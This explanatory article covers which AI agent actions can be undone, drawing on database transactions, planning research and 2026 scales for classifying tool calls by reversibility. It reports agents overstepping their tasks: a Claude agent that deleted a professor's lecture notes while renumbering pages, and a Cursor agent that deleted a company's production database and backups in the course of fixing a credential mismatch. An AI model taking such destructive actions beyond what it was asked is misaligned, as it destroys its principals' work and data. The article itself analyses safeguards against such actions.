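# Which AI agent actions can be undone or rehearsed, and when an agent should ask a human first

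## Agents, tool calls and the moment an action takes effect

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions and seeing their results. A chatbot only returns text, but an agent can send an email, issue a refund, change a database or install a new version of a program, so its mistakes can outlast the conversation. How freely an agent should act, and when it should stop and ask a person, depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action and whether anyone can see its effect beforehand in a preview, a copy or a simulation.

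A disputed story from Swedish television illustrates both questions. In mid-October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, and that the agent had deleted the whole season. According to the newspaper, many hundreds of days of work were lost and nobody could restore them (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The premiere was planned for 22 November, five weeks later (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*). The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown". After investigating, it blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

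TV4 issued its denial after an investigation, while *Aftonbladet*'s claim relies on what its sources said, so the case is poor evidence about AI agents. It is still useful for testing the two questions, because they concern the deletion, regardless of who or what gave the command.

The finished edit could not be recovered once the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, however, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says the editors had to cut the entire season again. TV4 moved the premiere into 2027. The programme could be replaced by redoing the work, but the old edit could not be restored. With a working backup, the same command on the same files would have been only a nuisance, so it was impossible to tell from the command alone whether the deletion could be undone.

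A list of the files about to be lost would have included the finished season, and most computer systems can produce such a list in seconds. But to discover that the backup was useless, somebody would have had to try restoring a file from it.

Agents sometimes delete things that nobody asked them to delete. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that was asked to renumber pages and also destroyed a year of lecture notes. The request sounded harmless, so catching such an action in time requires checking the individual steps the agent takes to fulfil the request.

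### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small shop tells an agent to write to Ms Lind and say that the shop will refund her lost order. The owner is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Ms Lind is not a principal, even if the agent reads her emails. This matters because an outsider can hide instructions in a message, hoping the model will follow them, an attack called prompt injection.

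The owner's words go first to the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and can block, delay or alter them. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an office expenses program. Its harness might include instructions for Claude to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. If such a rule is only an instruction, it depends on the model following it, whereas code that blocks the submission works whatever the model does.

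The harness sends the owner's words to the model together with a list of available tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The owner or the developer has the first chance to prevent the email here, by leaving the email tool off the list. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes settings that limit the model to some of its tools or to none.

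If the tool is on the list, the model can answer with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In this case the function might be "send_email", and the arguments would be an address and a text. The tool call does not itself send the email. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The best time to stop a mistake is after the model has written a tool call and before the harness executes it. The complete action is then on record, including the address and the wording, and nothing outside has changed. In Aalto University's course text *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, the application inspects and validates the request before executing it. OpenAI's "strict" setting makes a call conform to its schema, but a correctly formatted address may still belong to a different customer with the same name. The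 harness can also look up the address in the customer file or show the draft to the owner. Anthropic's applications let users choose a permission for each kind of action (always allow, needs approval, block), so an agent may read a calendar freely but must wait for consent before it sends an invitation.

Whether a product has this stopping place depends on how its developer built the harness. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a ready-made loop that runs each tool as soon as Claude calls it, and directs developers who need human approval to write the loop by hand. A single model response may also contain several tool calls, and a harness that checks only the first will run the others unchecked.

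With some tools, the developer usually cannot intervene at this stage. Anthropic runs web searches, page fetching and certain code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the developer's application is notified. One exception is when the model requests one of the application's own tools in the same batch. Otherwise, the developer can only choose whether to enable the tool. This lack of control matters less than it would for email, because these tools mostly read pages or run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where actions do not affect real systems.

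Once the harness approves the email to Ms Lind, it passes the message to an outside system, the shop's mail service. The service may still reject the message or hold it for a few seconds, but the harness no longer decides. Then comes the commit, the step at which a prepared change becomes final or visible to others. With a paper letter, this is the moment when the envelope drops into the postbox. With the email, it is the moment when the mail service hands the message to Ms Lind's provider. (Programmers also say "commit" when they save a change to a project's history, often on their own computer. In the present sense the commit comes later, when they publish the change or put it into service.)

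The delivered email is an external effect, a change outside the state that the agent's harness controls. A draft in the agent's own folder is not an external effect. Ms Lind may read the message, count on the money and tell her bank. The mail service reports success, the harness returns that report to the model, and the model chooses its next step. An agent corrects itself through this cycle of acting and observing, which works well within its own files. If a program fails a test, for example, the agent can rewrite it. After a commit, the agent can correct an error only by taking a further action, such as sending a second email to apologise for the first.

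Most cycles in a task don't include a commit of this kind. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent submits the receipts from a business trip. It first transcribes each photograph, extracts the amount and the vendor, and assigns a category. Only the submission itself interacts with the company's system.

### How common irreversible actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Claude classified each call, using the preceding instructions and conversation as context. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval,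 and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

These classifications are Claude's inferences from each call. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, although they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for example when a user's message was just the material an agent was moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its figures on human involvement as upper bounds, though it acknowledges that they could miss some involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work in systems Anthropic cannot observe. Claude also could not separate real use from tests. Some of the financial trades in the sample may never have taken place, and Anthropic believes that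 many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

The 0.8% figure also depends on the definition. A stricter definition would not count a mistaken email as irreversible if a quick correction could easily repair the harm. And because the researchers could not link calls into whole sessions, they could not see how actions combine. For example, deleting either a file or its copy is harmless while the other exists, but an agent that deletes both destroys the file.

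The sample also overrepresents work that is easy to undo. It is a sample of calls, so an agent that edits two hundred files counts two hundred times as much as an agent that sends one letter. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers habitually keep earlier versions of their files. The share of irreversible actions would probably be higher in sales, finance or customer service, where agents were still rare during the study period of late 2025 and early 2026.

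Even taken at face value, 0.8% is not negligible, since it amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. A small share of calls can also affect a large share of tasks. An agent may make a hundred calls in one task, and if each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the probability that at least one was irreversible would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because irreversible actions cluster in certain kinds of work. The irreversible call is also often the purpose of the task, as when an agent reads and drafts for an hour in order to send one message. The volume of agent work is growing too. Anthropic reported in a later study of its coding agent, Claude Code, that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

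Each of the three percentages describes all calls together, so we can't tell from them whether people watch over the irreversible calls in particular. The February study does report that human involvement falls as tasks become harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That seems reasonable for file edits, since a user who notices a bad edit can stop the agent and restore the old version. But interrupting the agent can't undo an email it has already sent. Claude Code also stops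 on its own, and about 11% of those stops were requests for approval or confirmation before an action, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

The same study had Claude score the risk of each call from 1 to 10, separately from whether the action was irreversible, and the riskier actions were not always the irreversible ones. Severity is the size of the harm if an action goes wrong. A meeting reminder can't be unsent, yet calls of that type averaged a risk of only 1.7, while fixes to live web applications, which a developer can often reverse by restoring the previous version, averaged 3.6. Permission is the principal's consent, and the shop owner's consent to an email doesn't make it retrievable or show that the address is wrong. Confidence is the model's own estimate that an action is right, and it has no effect on whether an email sent to the wrong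 address can be recalled.

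## What it means to undo an action

Database engineers had to define exactly what undoing an action means long before AI agents existed. A computer can fail halfway through a bank transfer, after debiting one account but before crediting the other, and the debit then has to be reversed. To handle such failures, they developed the transaction, a group of actions that either all take effect or none do. A transaction commits once all its steps have succeeded. If something goes wrong before that, it aborts, and the database system removes the changes made so far.

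### Three kinds of database action

Computer scientist Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) divides the actions in a transaction into unprotected, protected and real ones. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, doesn't need to be undone because nobody depends on the old contents. A protected action, such as changing a database record, "can and must be undone or redone" when the transaction aborts or when the system must rebuild the record after a failure. With a real action, "once done, the action cannot be undone". Gray's examples involve cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

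A database protects its records with a log. Each time the system changes a record, it writes the old and new values to the log. It keeps the log on several storage devices so that a single failure can't destroy it. To undo a transaction, the system uses that transaction's log entries to restore the old values. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance. The log only restores records, so it can't reverse a transaction's effects outside the database.

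A log also cannot bring back banknotes that a machine has paid out. A database system therefore first records a real action and carries it out only at the commit, when the transaction can no longer abort.

Gray also counted the commit itself as a real action. After a commit, the only way to correct a mistake is to run another transaction, which Gray called a compensating transaction. If a firm has underpaid an employee, for example, it makes a second payment for the difference. Bookkeepers had worked this way for centuries, annotating a wrong entry and adding a correcting one but never altering the original.

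Compensation is unavoidable when several organisations are involved, as in Gray's example of a travel agent. The customer regards the trip as one purchase, but the airline, the car rental firm and the hotel each regard their own booking as complete. If the customer changes plans, the travel agent can't abort those bookings and has to cancel them one by one. Gray proposed that each step should record, as it runs, which compensating transaction would reverse it. If all else failed, that transaction might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

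*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) defines a saga as a long transaction that can be written as a sequence of shorter ones, with other users' transactions allowed to run in between. The database system guarantees that either all the steps succeed or compensating transactions run to "amend a partial execution". These may not fully restore the earlier state, because other people can see each step as soon as it commits. By the time a travel agent cancels a hotel room, for example, the hotel may already have turned another guest away.

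The same distinction applies to an AI agent's actions. An action is reversible if the principal can restore the prior state exactly, using means the principal already has. It is compensable if exact restoration is impossible but someone can make up for the harm at a limited loss, as when a hotel refunds a booking but keeps a fee. It is irreversible if neither is possible. Some of Gray's real actions are compensable. A cash machine can't retrieve notes it paid out by mistake, but the bank can often charge them to the customer's account.

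### Undoing as a way back

A database designer builds the undo for a protected action in advance. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, define reversibility more generally. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) call an action reversible if some sequence of available actions leads back to the state before it. The sequence may be long, and none of its actions needs to have been labelled as an undo. In symbols, an action *a* is reversible in a state *s* if there is a sequence of actions π such that π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*, where *a*[*s*] is the state after taking *a* in *s*.

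Suppose the shop's agent manages a catalogue in which a mug can cost 10, 12 or 15 euros, and it can set any of these prices at any time. If it changes the price to 10, it can undo the change by setting the price back to 12 or 15, whichever it was before. Setting the price to 10 is therefore universally reversible, meaning that for every state in which the agent can take the action, some sequence of actions restores that state. It is not uniformly reversible, because that would require one fixed sequence that works for all of those states. The catalogue shows 10 euros after the change whatever the old price was, so a fixed sequence would always lead to the same price and could not restore both 12 and 15.

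A different command, "cut the price from 12 to 10", works only when the mug costs 12 euros, so setting the price to 12 always undoes it. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that explains why: one fixed undo works in every state only if the action's preconditions specify everything that the action and its undo touch. The old price is a precondition of "cut the price from 12 to 10" but not of "set the price to 10", so somebody has to write it down before the agent runs the second command. The same is usually true of commands that overwrite a file or a setting.

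An action may also be reversible in some states and not in others, as a deletion is with and without a working backup.

These definitions assume that each action has one known result. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends them to actions whose results vary. An action is weakly reversible if each of its possible results can be undone when the later steps go well. It is strongly reversible if undoing any of those results is certain to succeed eventually.

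In one of their examples, someone airs a room by opening a closed door and a closed window. Closing the window again may break it, and no available action can repair it, so opening the two is only weakly reversible. If the example is changed so that the window closes safely when the door is shut first and there is no draught, opening them becomes strongly reversible, because the person can shut the door and then the window. The door may not shut at the first attempt, but the person can keep trying. The guarantee assumes that each attempt has some chance of success. A company with an untested backup has only weak reversibility, since it will get its data back if the backup works.

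Even with a complete description of the world, it can be very hard to work out whether an action can be undone. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) proved in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* that deciding weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution. Deciding strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the description. Many everyday actions, though, can be undone in a single obvious step. For agents' tool calls, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) shorten the search in *POLAR* by having a person list the inverse of each tool in advance.

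A more practical problem is that the state in a planning model contains only what its author put there. If the catalogue model omits the customers who saw the mug at 10 euros, setting the price back counts as a complete restoration. The definition also doesn't specify who can carry out the steps that restore the earlier state.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) address both gaps. Their five-level scale for classifying agents' tools includes three requirements for exact restoration. First, a full record of the prior state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the principal must already be able to write that state back without anyone else intervening. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

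On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the deletion took about nine seconds and also removed all volume-level backups, as Mason Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Three months of reservations at first appeared to be lost.

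However, the record still existed in disaster backups that Railway kept at another site. Railway's staff restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane getting in touch, and Tom's Hardware (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. But Crane had no access to those backups, so PocketOS couldn't write the old state back itself, and the business was in chaos for about 30 hours. Under Waghmare and Sufi's requirements, the deletion was not exactly restorable, although PocketOS got all its data back.

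Whether Railway offered an undo also depended on how the volume was deleted. In Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through the web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it. Deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately, with no option to undo them. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

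The old state can also go unrecorded in more ordinary work. Waghmare and Sufi tested six tools for Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, and SQLite, a small database program. They ran 16 scenarios with two text samples each, and repeated all 32 observations with identical results. One of the SQLite tools, which changes values in a table, committed its change before reporting success. The database's ROLLBACK command cancels only open transactions, so it could not undo the change. When the researchers had saved the old values beforehand, they could restore them.

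Sometimes the record is incomplete. A programmer using Git "stages" changes to select what will go into the next saved version, and the staged text may differ from the text in the working file. One of the tools removes files from this selection. Adding a file again restored the selection if the programmer had staged the whole file. If the programmer had staged only some of the changes, adding the file again selected the current working text instead of the earlier selection.

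Waghmare and Sufi found a less obvious exception in Git's commit command, which saves a new version in the project's history. The documented undo is a "soft reset", which takes the history back one step and leaves the files alone. It restored everything the researchers measured after an ordinary commit, but not after a commit that completed a merge, the joining of two lines of work. While a merge is pending, Git keeps three markers that describe it. In both samples, the reset restored the history, the staged changes and the working files but not the markers, so Git no longer had a record that a merge was in progress. The researchers had listed the commit command as restorable in their own registry of tools because of this reset. They note that another procedure might still recover the markers.

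In SQLite, creating a table and then dropping it normally returned the database to its earlier state. But if the new table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite also created an internal table for the counters, which remained after the drop, empty and unlikely to be noticed by most users. Whether this counts as full restoration depends on which parts of the database matter. Waghmare and Sufi decided before measuring that they would compare the tables and their rows and ignore how SQLite arranges them on disk. The leftover table therefore counts as a difference, and their registry classes creating a table as compensable.

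Whether closing a browser tab can be undone also depends on details that aren't visible in the command. Waghmare and Sufi entered drafts into five versions of a form, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. One version saved nothing, one used session storage, which belongs to a single tab, and one saved every change in local storage, which stays on the computer. The fourth saved only the first edit in local storage, and the fifth was an editor for formatted text that saved nothing. They ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, using two drafts, and every repetition gave the same outcome.

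| Version of the form | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | Nothing | Final draft | Nothing |
| Session storage | Nothing | Final draft | Nothing |
| Local storage, every change | Final draft | Final draft | Final draft |
| Local storage, first edit only | First edit | Final draft | First edit |
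| Rich-text editor, no saving | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Restarting the browser erased more than closing a tab did. In Chromium and Firefox, drafts in an unsaved form or in session storage disappeared, but the final text remained in local storage if the user kept the same browser profile. The results for Safari may partly reflect the test method, because the researchers operated it through its ordinary window and automated the other two. Still, an agent that issues the command "close tab" can't tell whether the user's draft will survive unless it knows how the page saves text and which browser is running.

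Even with a perfect record and full access, an agent can't undo a change once an outsider has seen it. If the shop deletes its own copy of the email to Ms Lind, she still knows what it said. Waghmare and Sufi treat every intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if somebody can delete the stored message. That is stricter than the definitions above, under which an email with a harmless error would be compensable.

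Applied literally, the ban on outside observers would rule out many ordinary changes. For example, when an agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar, the calendar may automatically notify guests from other companies. Waghmare and Sufi disregard such incidental notices in their specification and classify the change by whether the principal can restore the calendar entry. They acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. If a guest reads the notice and cancels a flight, restoring the entry will not restore the ticket.

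### When going back destroys newer work

Even when the principal has a full record and the access to use it, undoing an action can cause damage, because other people keep working in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi compared three policies for recovering text files that a tool had edited on an agent's behalf. The simplest restores a saved copy of the whole original file. A more cautious policy does this only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, uses the saved original to remove the agent's change and keep later ones. The researchers tested each policy in four situations with four variants of the text, for a total of 48 observations.

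When nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit, all three policies restored the original exactly. When a second writer had since changed a different paragraph, putting back the whole file erased that later work in all four variants. The cautious policy left the file alone, which kept the later work but also kept the agent's mistake. Only the merge removed the agent's edit and preserved the other writer's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge also left the file unchanged for a person to sort out, while putting back the whole file again erased the later edit. In the remaining situation, the software could not save a copy of the original beforehand, so it blocked the agent's edit.

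The experiment shows that a restoration can match the original byte for byte and still be harmful, but it gives no estimate of how often an undo destroys somebody's work. The four variants differed only in their characters and line endings and never produced different results, so the 48 observations come down to ten distinct cases, which Waghmare and Sufi chose deliberately.

The same problem appeared in the other two programs. In Git, an agent made a commit and then a contributor added another. The documented undo takes the history back one step, so it removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file remained on disk. In SQLite, dropping a table the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have passed.

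A check immediately before the undo prevented this damage. In Git, the researchers' software first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest, and did nothing if it was not. For values in SQLite, the researchers wrote a reversal that changed a row only if it still held the value the agent had written. It restored the right value even when other rows had changed, and left the newer value alone when somebody had changed the same row. In all these tests the other person had finished before the undo began, so the researchers did not test what happens if someone saves a change between the check and the undo.

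Gray had described the underlying problem in 1981. Gray wrote that if one transaction changes a record, a second changes it again and the first then aborts, the second update should survive. Gray solved this exactly for quantities that change only by addition and subtraction, by recording the size of the change rather than the old and new values. Suppose an agent wrongly credits a customer with 50 euros, raising the balance from 200 to 250, and the customer then pays in 100. Restoring the old balance of 200 would wipe out the payment. Subtracting 50 from the current balance of 350 leaves 300, the balance the customer would have had without the mistake. The method works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. Gray added that no one knew how far it could be generalised.

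A good undo has to produce the state that would exist now if the agent had not made the mistake. The basic planning definition instead restores the earlier state, which is correct only if nothing else has changed. For the customer, that would mean a balance of 200 euros. Because other people have acted since, the correct balance is 300 euros, which never existed before the undo. A three-way merge produces the correct state for separate paragraphs, and subtraction does so for balances.

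Often nobody can say what state things would be in without the mistake, because later decisions depended on it. If a customer saw 250 euros in the account, including 50 added by mistake, and spent all of it, subtracting the 50 creates a debt that would not otherwise exist. Gray mentions an early proposal by Davies and Bjork for a database that would track which transactions had used which data, so that a correction could reach everything that relied on an error. Most people who looked at the idea gave it up because of the bookkeeping it needed, and Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

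## Scales for classifying actions by reversibility

A developer can sort an agent's actions into a few classes in advance and set a rule for each, for example that the agent may write drafts freely but must ask before it pays. This is useful because nobody can investigate the backups, permissions and later changes behind every tool call before the agent makes it. Three proposals from 2026 define the classes differently.

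Waghmare and Sufi use five levels, R0 to R4, each with a default policy. At R0 the agent acts alone, and at R1 it acts and then notifies its principal. At R2 it asks first or draws on a budget the principal has already approved, and at R3 it asks every time. It never takes an R4 action on its own authority, though a person may authorise one. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes to work out how disruptive it is when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Kang and colleagues' POLAR system, which looks for a way to undo each call before allowing it, has five tiers and converts them into a score from 0 to 1.

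| Possible recovery | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | POLAR, with the score of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | R0, no effect | Idempotent | No tier (read-only tools) |
| The old state comes back exactly | R1, restorable | Reversible | T1, another tool is the exact inverse: *w*. T2, the action can undo itself while a stated condition holds: *w*, otherwise 0 |
| A further action makes up for the change at a limited loss | R2, compensable | Compensable | T3, compensation with a named loss: *w* × (1 − loss) |
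| Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | R3, hard to recover | No separate class | No separate tier |
| No recovery | R4, irreversible | Irreversible | T4, uses up a resource: 0. T5, has an effect on the outside world: 0 |

In POLAR's scores, *w* is a number up to 1 that shows how confident an entry's writer is in that entry. The loss is the writer's estimate of what remains lost after compensation.

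Only Waghmare and Sufi's scale has a class, R3, for cases like the PocketOS database, which Railway's staff could recover but PocketOS could not. R3 also includes changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical objects, even if the principal could easily reverse them, so it is partly a warning about consequences.

A scale for banks mixes the two ideas further. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) grade twelve classes of action in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. They label moving funds irreversible and notifying a customer "hard to reverse". They label deploying software to production "irreversible and risk-amplifying", although developers can often restore the previous version. They label delegating work to another agent only "amplifying", which describes how far harm might spread but not whether anyone could undo it.

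### One trip on three scales

Zhai and colleagues' benchmark, StreamBench, includes a task in which an agent plans a trip, books it and pays. They classified each step on their own scale. The other two columns below show the same steps classified by the published definitions, assuming that the traveller is visiting a customer, that the agent emails the customer the itinerary, and that the airline refunds a cancelled booking minus a fee.

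| Step | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and hotels, check visa rules | Idempotent | R0 | No tier |
| Draft the itinerary in a private file | Reversible | R1 | T1 |
| Email the itinerary to the customer | Compensable | R4 | T5 |
| Book the flight | Compensable | R2 | T3 |
| Pay for the flight | Irreversible | R2 | T3 |

The scales classify the private work the same way but differ on the email and the payment. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible because the customer has already received it. Either can be right, depending on the email's contents. A correction can fix a wrong arrival time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential price list that the agent attached by mistake.

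Zhai and colleagues give a settled financial transaction as an example of an irreversible action and a ticket cancelled for a fee as an example of a compensable one. But when an airline cancels a ticket and returns most of the money, it compensates for both the booking and the payment, so the payment looks irreversible only if one considers it separately from the booking.

These differences would affect whether an agent asks before booking. Under Waghmare and Sufi's default policy, it would ask unless the traveller had approved a budget. POLAR would let the booking through without asking if its score was at least 0.80, but both would stop the email.

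### What a change of plan costs

According to Zhai and colleagues, the reversibility of an agent's past actions limits how well it can adapt when the user changes the plan. They describe a task *T* by its reversibility ratio:

ρ(*T*) = (number of idempotent and reversible tools) / (number of tools available for the task)

The travel task has eight idempotent or reversible steps, four compensable ones and two irreversible ones. If every step used its own tool, the ratio would be 8/14, or about 0.57.

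Zhai and colleagues derive from this ratio that an agent taking *n* actions should expect at least (1 − ρ) × *n* of them to carry unavoidable costs. That doesn't follow, because the ratio counts tools, and the agent may use some of them far more than others. Suppose it has one search tool and three payment tools, so that ρ is 0.25. If it searches 19 times and pays once, the formula gives at least 15 costly actions, but there is at most one. A similar gap appears in published figures. Waghmare and Sufi label 115 of the 536 tools in their registry R4, or 21.5%, whereas Anthropic's study classified only 0.8% of calls as irreversible. The two studies define the term differently, but a gap of that size suggests that the share of irreversible tools is a poor guide to the share of irreversible actions.

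The paper's central proposition covers an agent whose earlier action conflicts with the user's new instructions. If the action was idempotent, the agent can adapt with no overhead. If it was reversible, the overhead is that of running the inverse action. If it was compensable, the agent incurs overhead that no algorithm can avoid, and if it was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions.

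The proof restates the four definitions, so no experiment could refute the proposition. In two cases it goes slightly beyond the definitions. First, the action that makes up for a compensable one might be free. Second, the irreversible class includes actions whose compensation exists but is prohibitively expensive, so satisfying the new instructions may be ruinous but not impossible. The practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. A better planner can't unsend an email, but a developer can add a cancellation function or put irreversible steps last.

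The name "idempotent" causes a separate problem. Zhai and colleagues say that idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, but then give the usual formula, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), which means that doing the action twice has the same result as doing it once. Reading a file fits both descriptions, but deleting a file fits only the formula, since the file is gone whether it is deleted once or twice. Programmers care about idempotence because it makes an action safe to repeat when a connection drops, which is unrelated to whether the action can be undone. By the formula alone, deleting the only copy of a file would take no effort to correct. The proposition therefore needs the verbal definition, and "no effect", Waghmare and Sufi's name for R0, is the better name.

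Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for responding to a revision, called earliest-conflict rollback. The agent goes through its past actions in order and asks a language model whether each compensable or irreversible one is still valid. It stops at the first invalid action and returns to the point just before it. It then reverses or compensates for the steps after that point, where it can, and plans the rest of the task again. They prove that no other return point has a lower cost, assuming that costs never fall as the agent goes further back and that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with a revision.

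The proof compares return points and assumes that the agent undoes everything after the one it chooses. Suppose an agent books a hotel and then a flight, and the traveller asks for a different hotel. Under the rule, the agent cancels both bookings and pays both fees, although cancelling the hotel alone would be enough. The published algorithm also undoes steps in the order the agent took them, which fails for some reversible actions. For example, an agent that created a folder and then put a file in it has to remove the file before the folder.

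StreamBench tested the rule on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. In 1,008 runs, the user revised the instructions partway through, and a separate DeepSeek model scored the outcome from 1 to 5. Agents that followed the rule scored 3.07 on average and discarded 0.78 steps of finished work. Agents that compensated for everything and started again discarded 11.41 steps and scored 3.17, which is within the margin of error of the rule's score. Agents that only read the new instructions and carried on scored 2.78, and agents that ignored them scored 1.99.

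The design of the benchmark accounts for much of the 14.6-fold difference. Zhai and colleagues wrote each revision to contradict the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, and always delivered it straight after that action. Following the rule therefore meant undoing about one step, while a restart also discarded all the preparation. In a separate test with a scripted stand-in for the model, when revisions came after all such actions, the rule discarded 2.10 steps and a restart discarded 7.67. The rule also used more tokens (the units of text a model processes), about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000 for a restart. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, following the rule scored 2.07 and ignoring the user scored 2.08.

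The results only partly support the idea that reversibility limits adaptation. Zhai and colleagues varied the ratio by enabling more or fewer compensable and irreversible tools. As it fell from 1.0 to 0.25, the rule's score dropped from 3.70 to 2.92. But agents that knew the revised instructions from the start also did worse, falling from 3.89 to 3.36, so some of the tasks were harder. The gap between the two scores better measures how much a late change lowers the score. It was 0.19 at a ratio of 1.0, then 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 as the ratio fell. The gap was clearly wider when agents had any compensable or irreversible tools, but having more of them did not widen it further.

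### The weakest step

POLAR scores a sequence of actions π by its least recoverable step, φ(π) = min φ(*u*), where *u* runs over the steps, and blocks the sequence if the score is below 0.80. If a traveller asks an airline's agent to change the baggage on a booking, move the flight and email a compensation certificate, the sequence gets the lowest of the three actions' scores.

Kang and colleagues put the baggage change in T2. With a confidence of 0.99 and its condition met, it scores 0.99. Moving the flight belongs in T3, because the fare difference may be lost. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, it scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Together the two changes score 0.855 and pass. Emailing the certificate is T5 and scores 0, so the whole sequence scores 0 and POLAR blocks it. The confidence and loss values here are illustrative, but both nonzero scores are among the only four that POLAR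 gave the 979 plans it approved: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81.

Taking the minimum ensures that harmless steps can't raise the score of a plan with an irreversible one. If the traveller made ten baggage changes as well as the other two requests, the average score would be about 0.90, well above the threshold, while the minimum would still be 0. But the minimum also ignores how small losses add up. Six flight changes score 0.855, the same as one, although the traveller may pay six times. POLAR calculates a cumulative loss but uses it only to choose among recovery plans that have already passed.

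The score also combines two quantities that call for different responses. A confidence of 0.90 with a loss of 0.05 gives 0.855 too, but there somebody should check whether the entry is right, while with a loss of 0.10 the traveller may want to know about the fee.

Kang and colleagues state that the score measures how recoverable an annotator judged an action to be, not whether the action is safe or the user has permitted it. An action can therefore score 0 without being dangerous. For example, POLAR's airline entries put handing a customer over to human staff in T5, alongside sending a certificate, though a handover is often the cautious choice.

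### What a label describes

The simplest system assigns a label to each tool name. POLAR's airline tools come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for customer service agents. The benchmark's written airline policy shows that a tool's name leaves out a lot.

A flight booking can change from compensable to irreversible just because time passes. If the customer takes the cheapest fare without insurance, the agent can cancel for a refund only in the first 24 hours, unless the airline cancels the flight. A business-class customer can cancel later too, as long as no part of the trip has been flown. Customers can't add insurance after booking, so the agent can't directly correct the choice to leave it out.

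The payment method also matters. The airline doesn't refund the unused part of a travel certificate, so a customer who pays a 250-dollar fare with a 300-dollar certificate loses 50 dollars. Paying by card avoids that loss, even though the two calls use the same tool and differ in only one argument.

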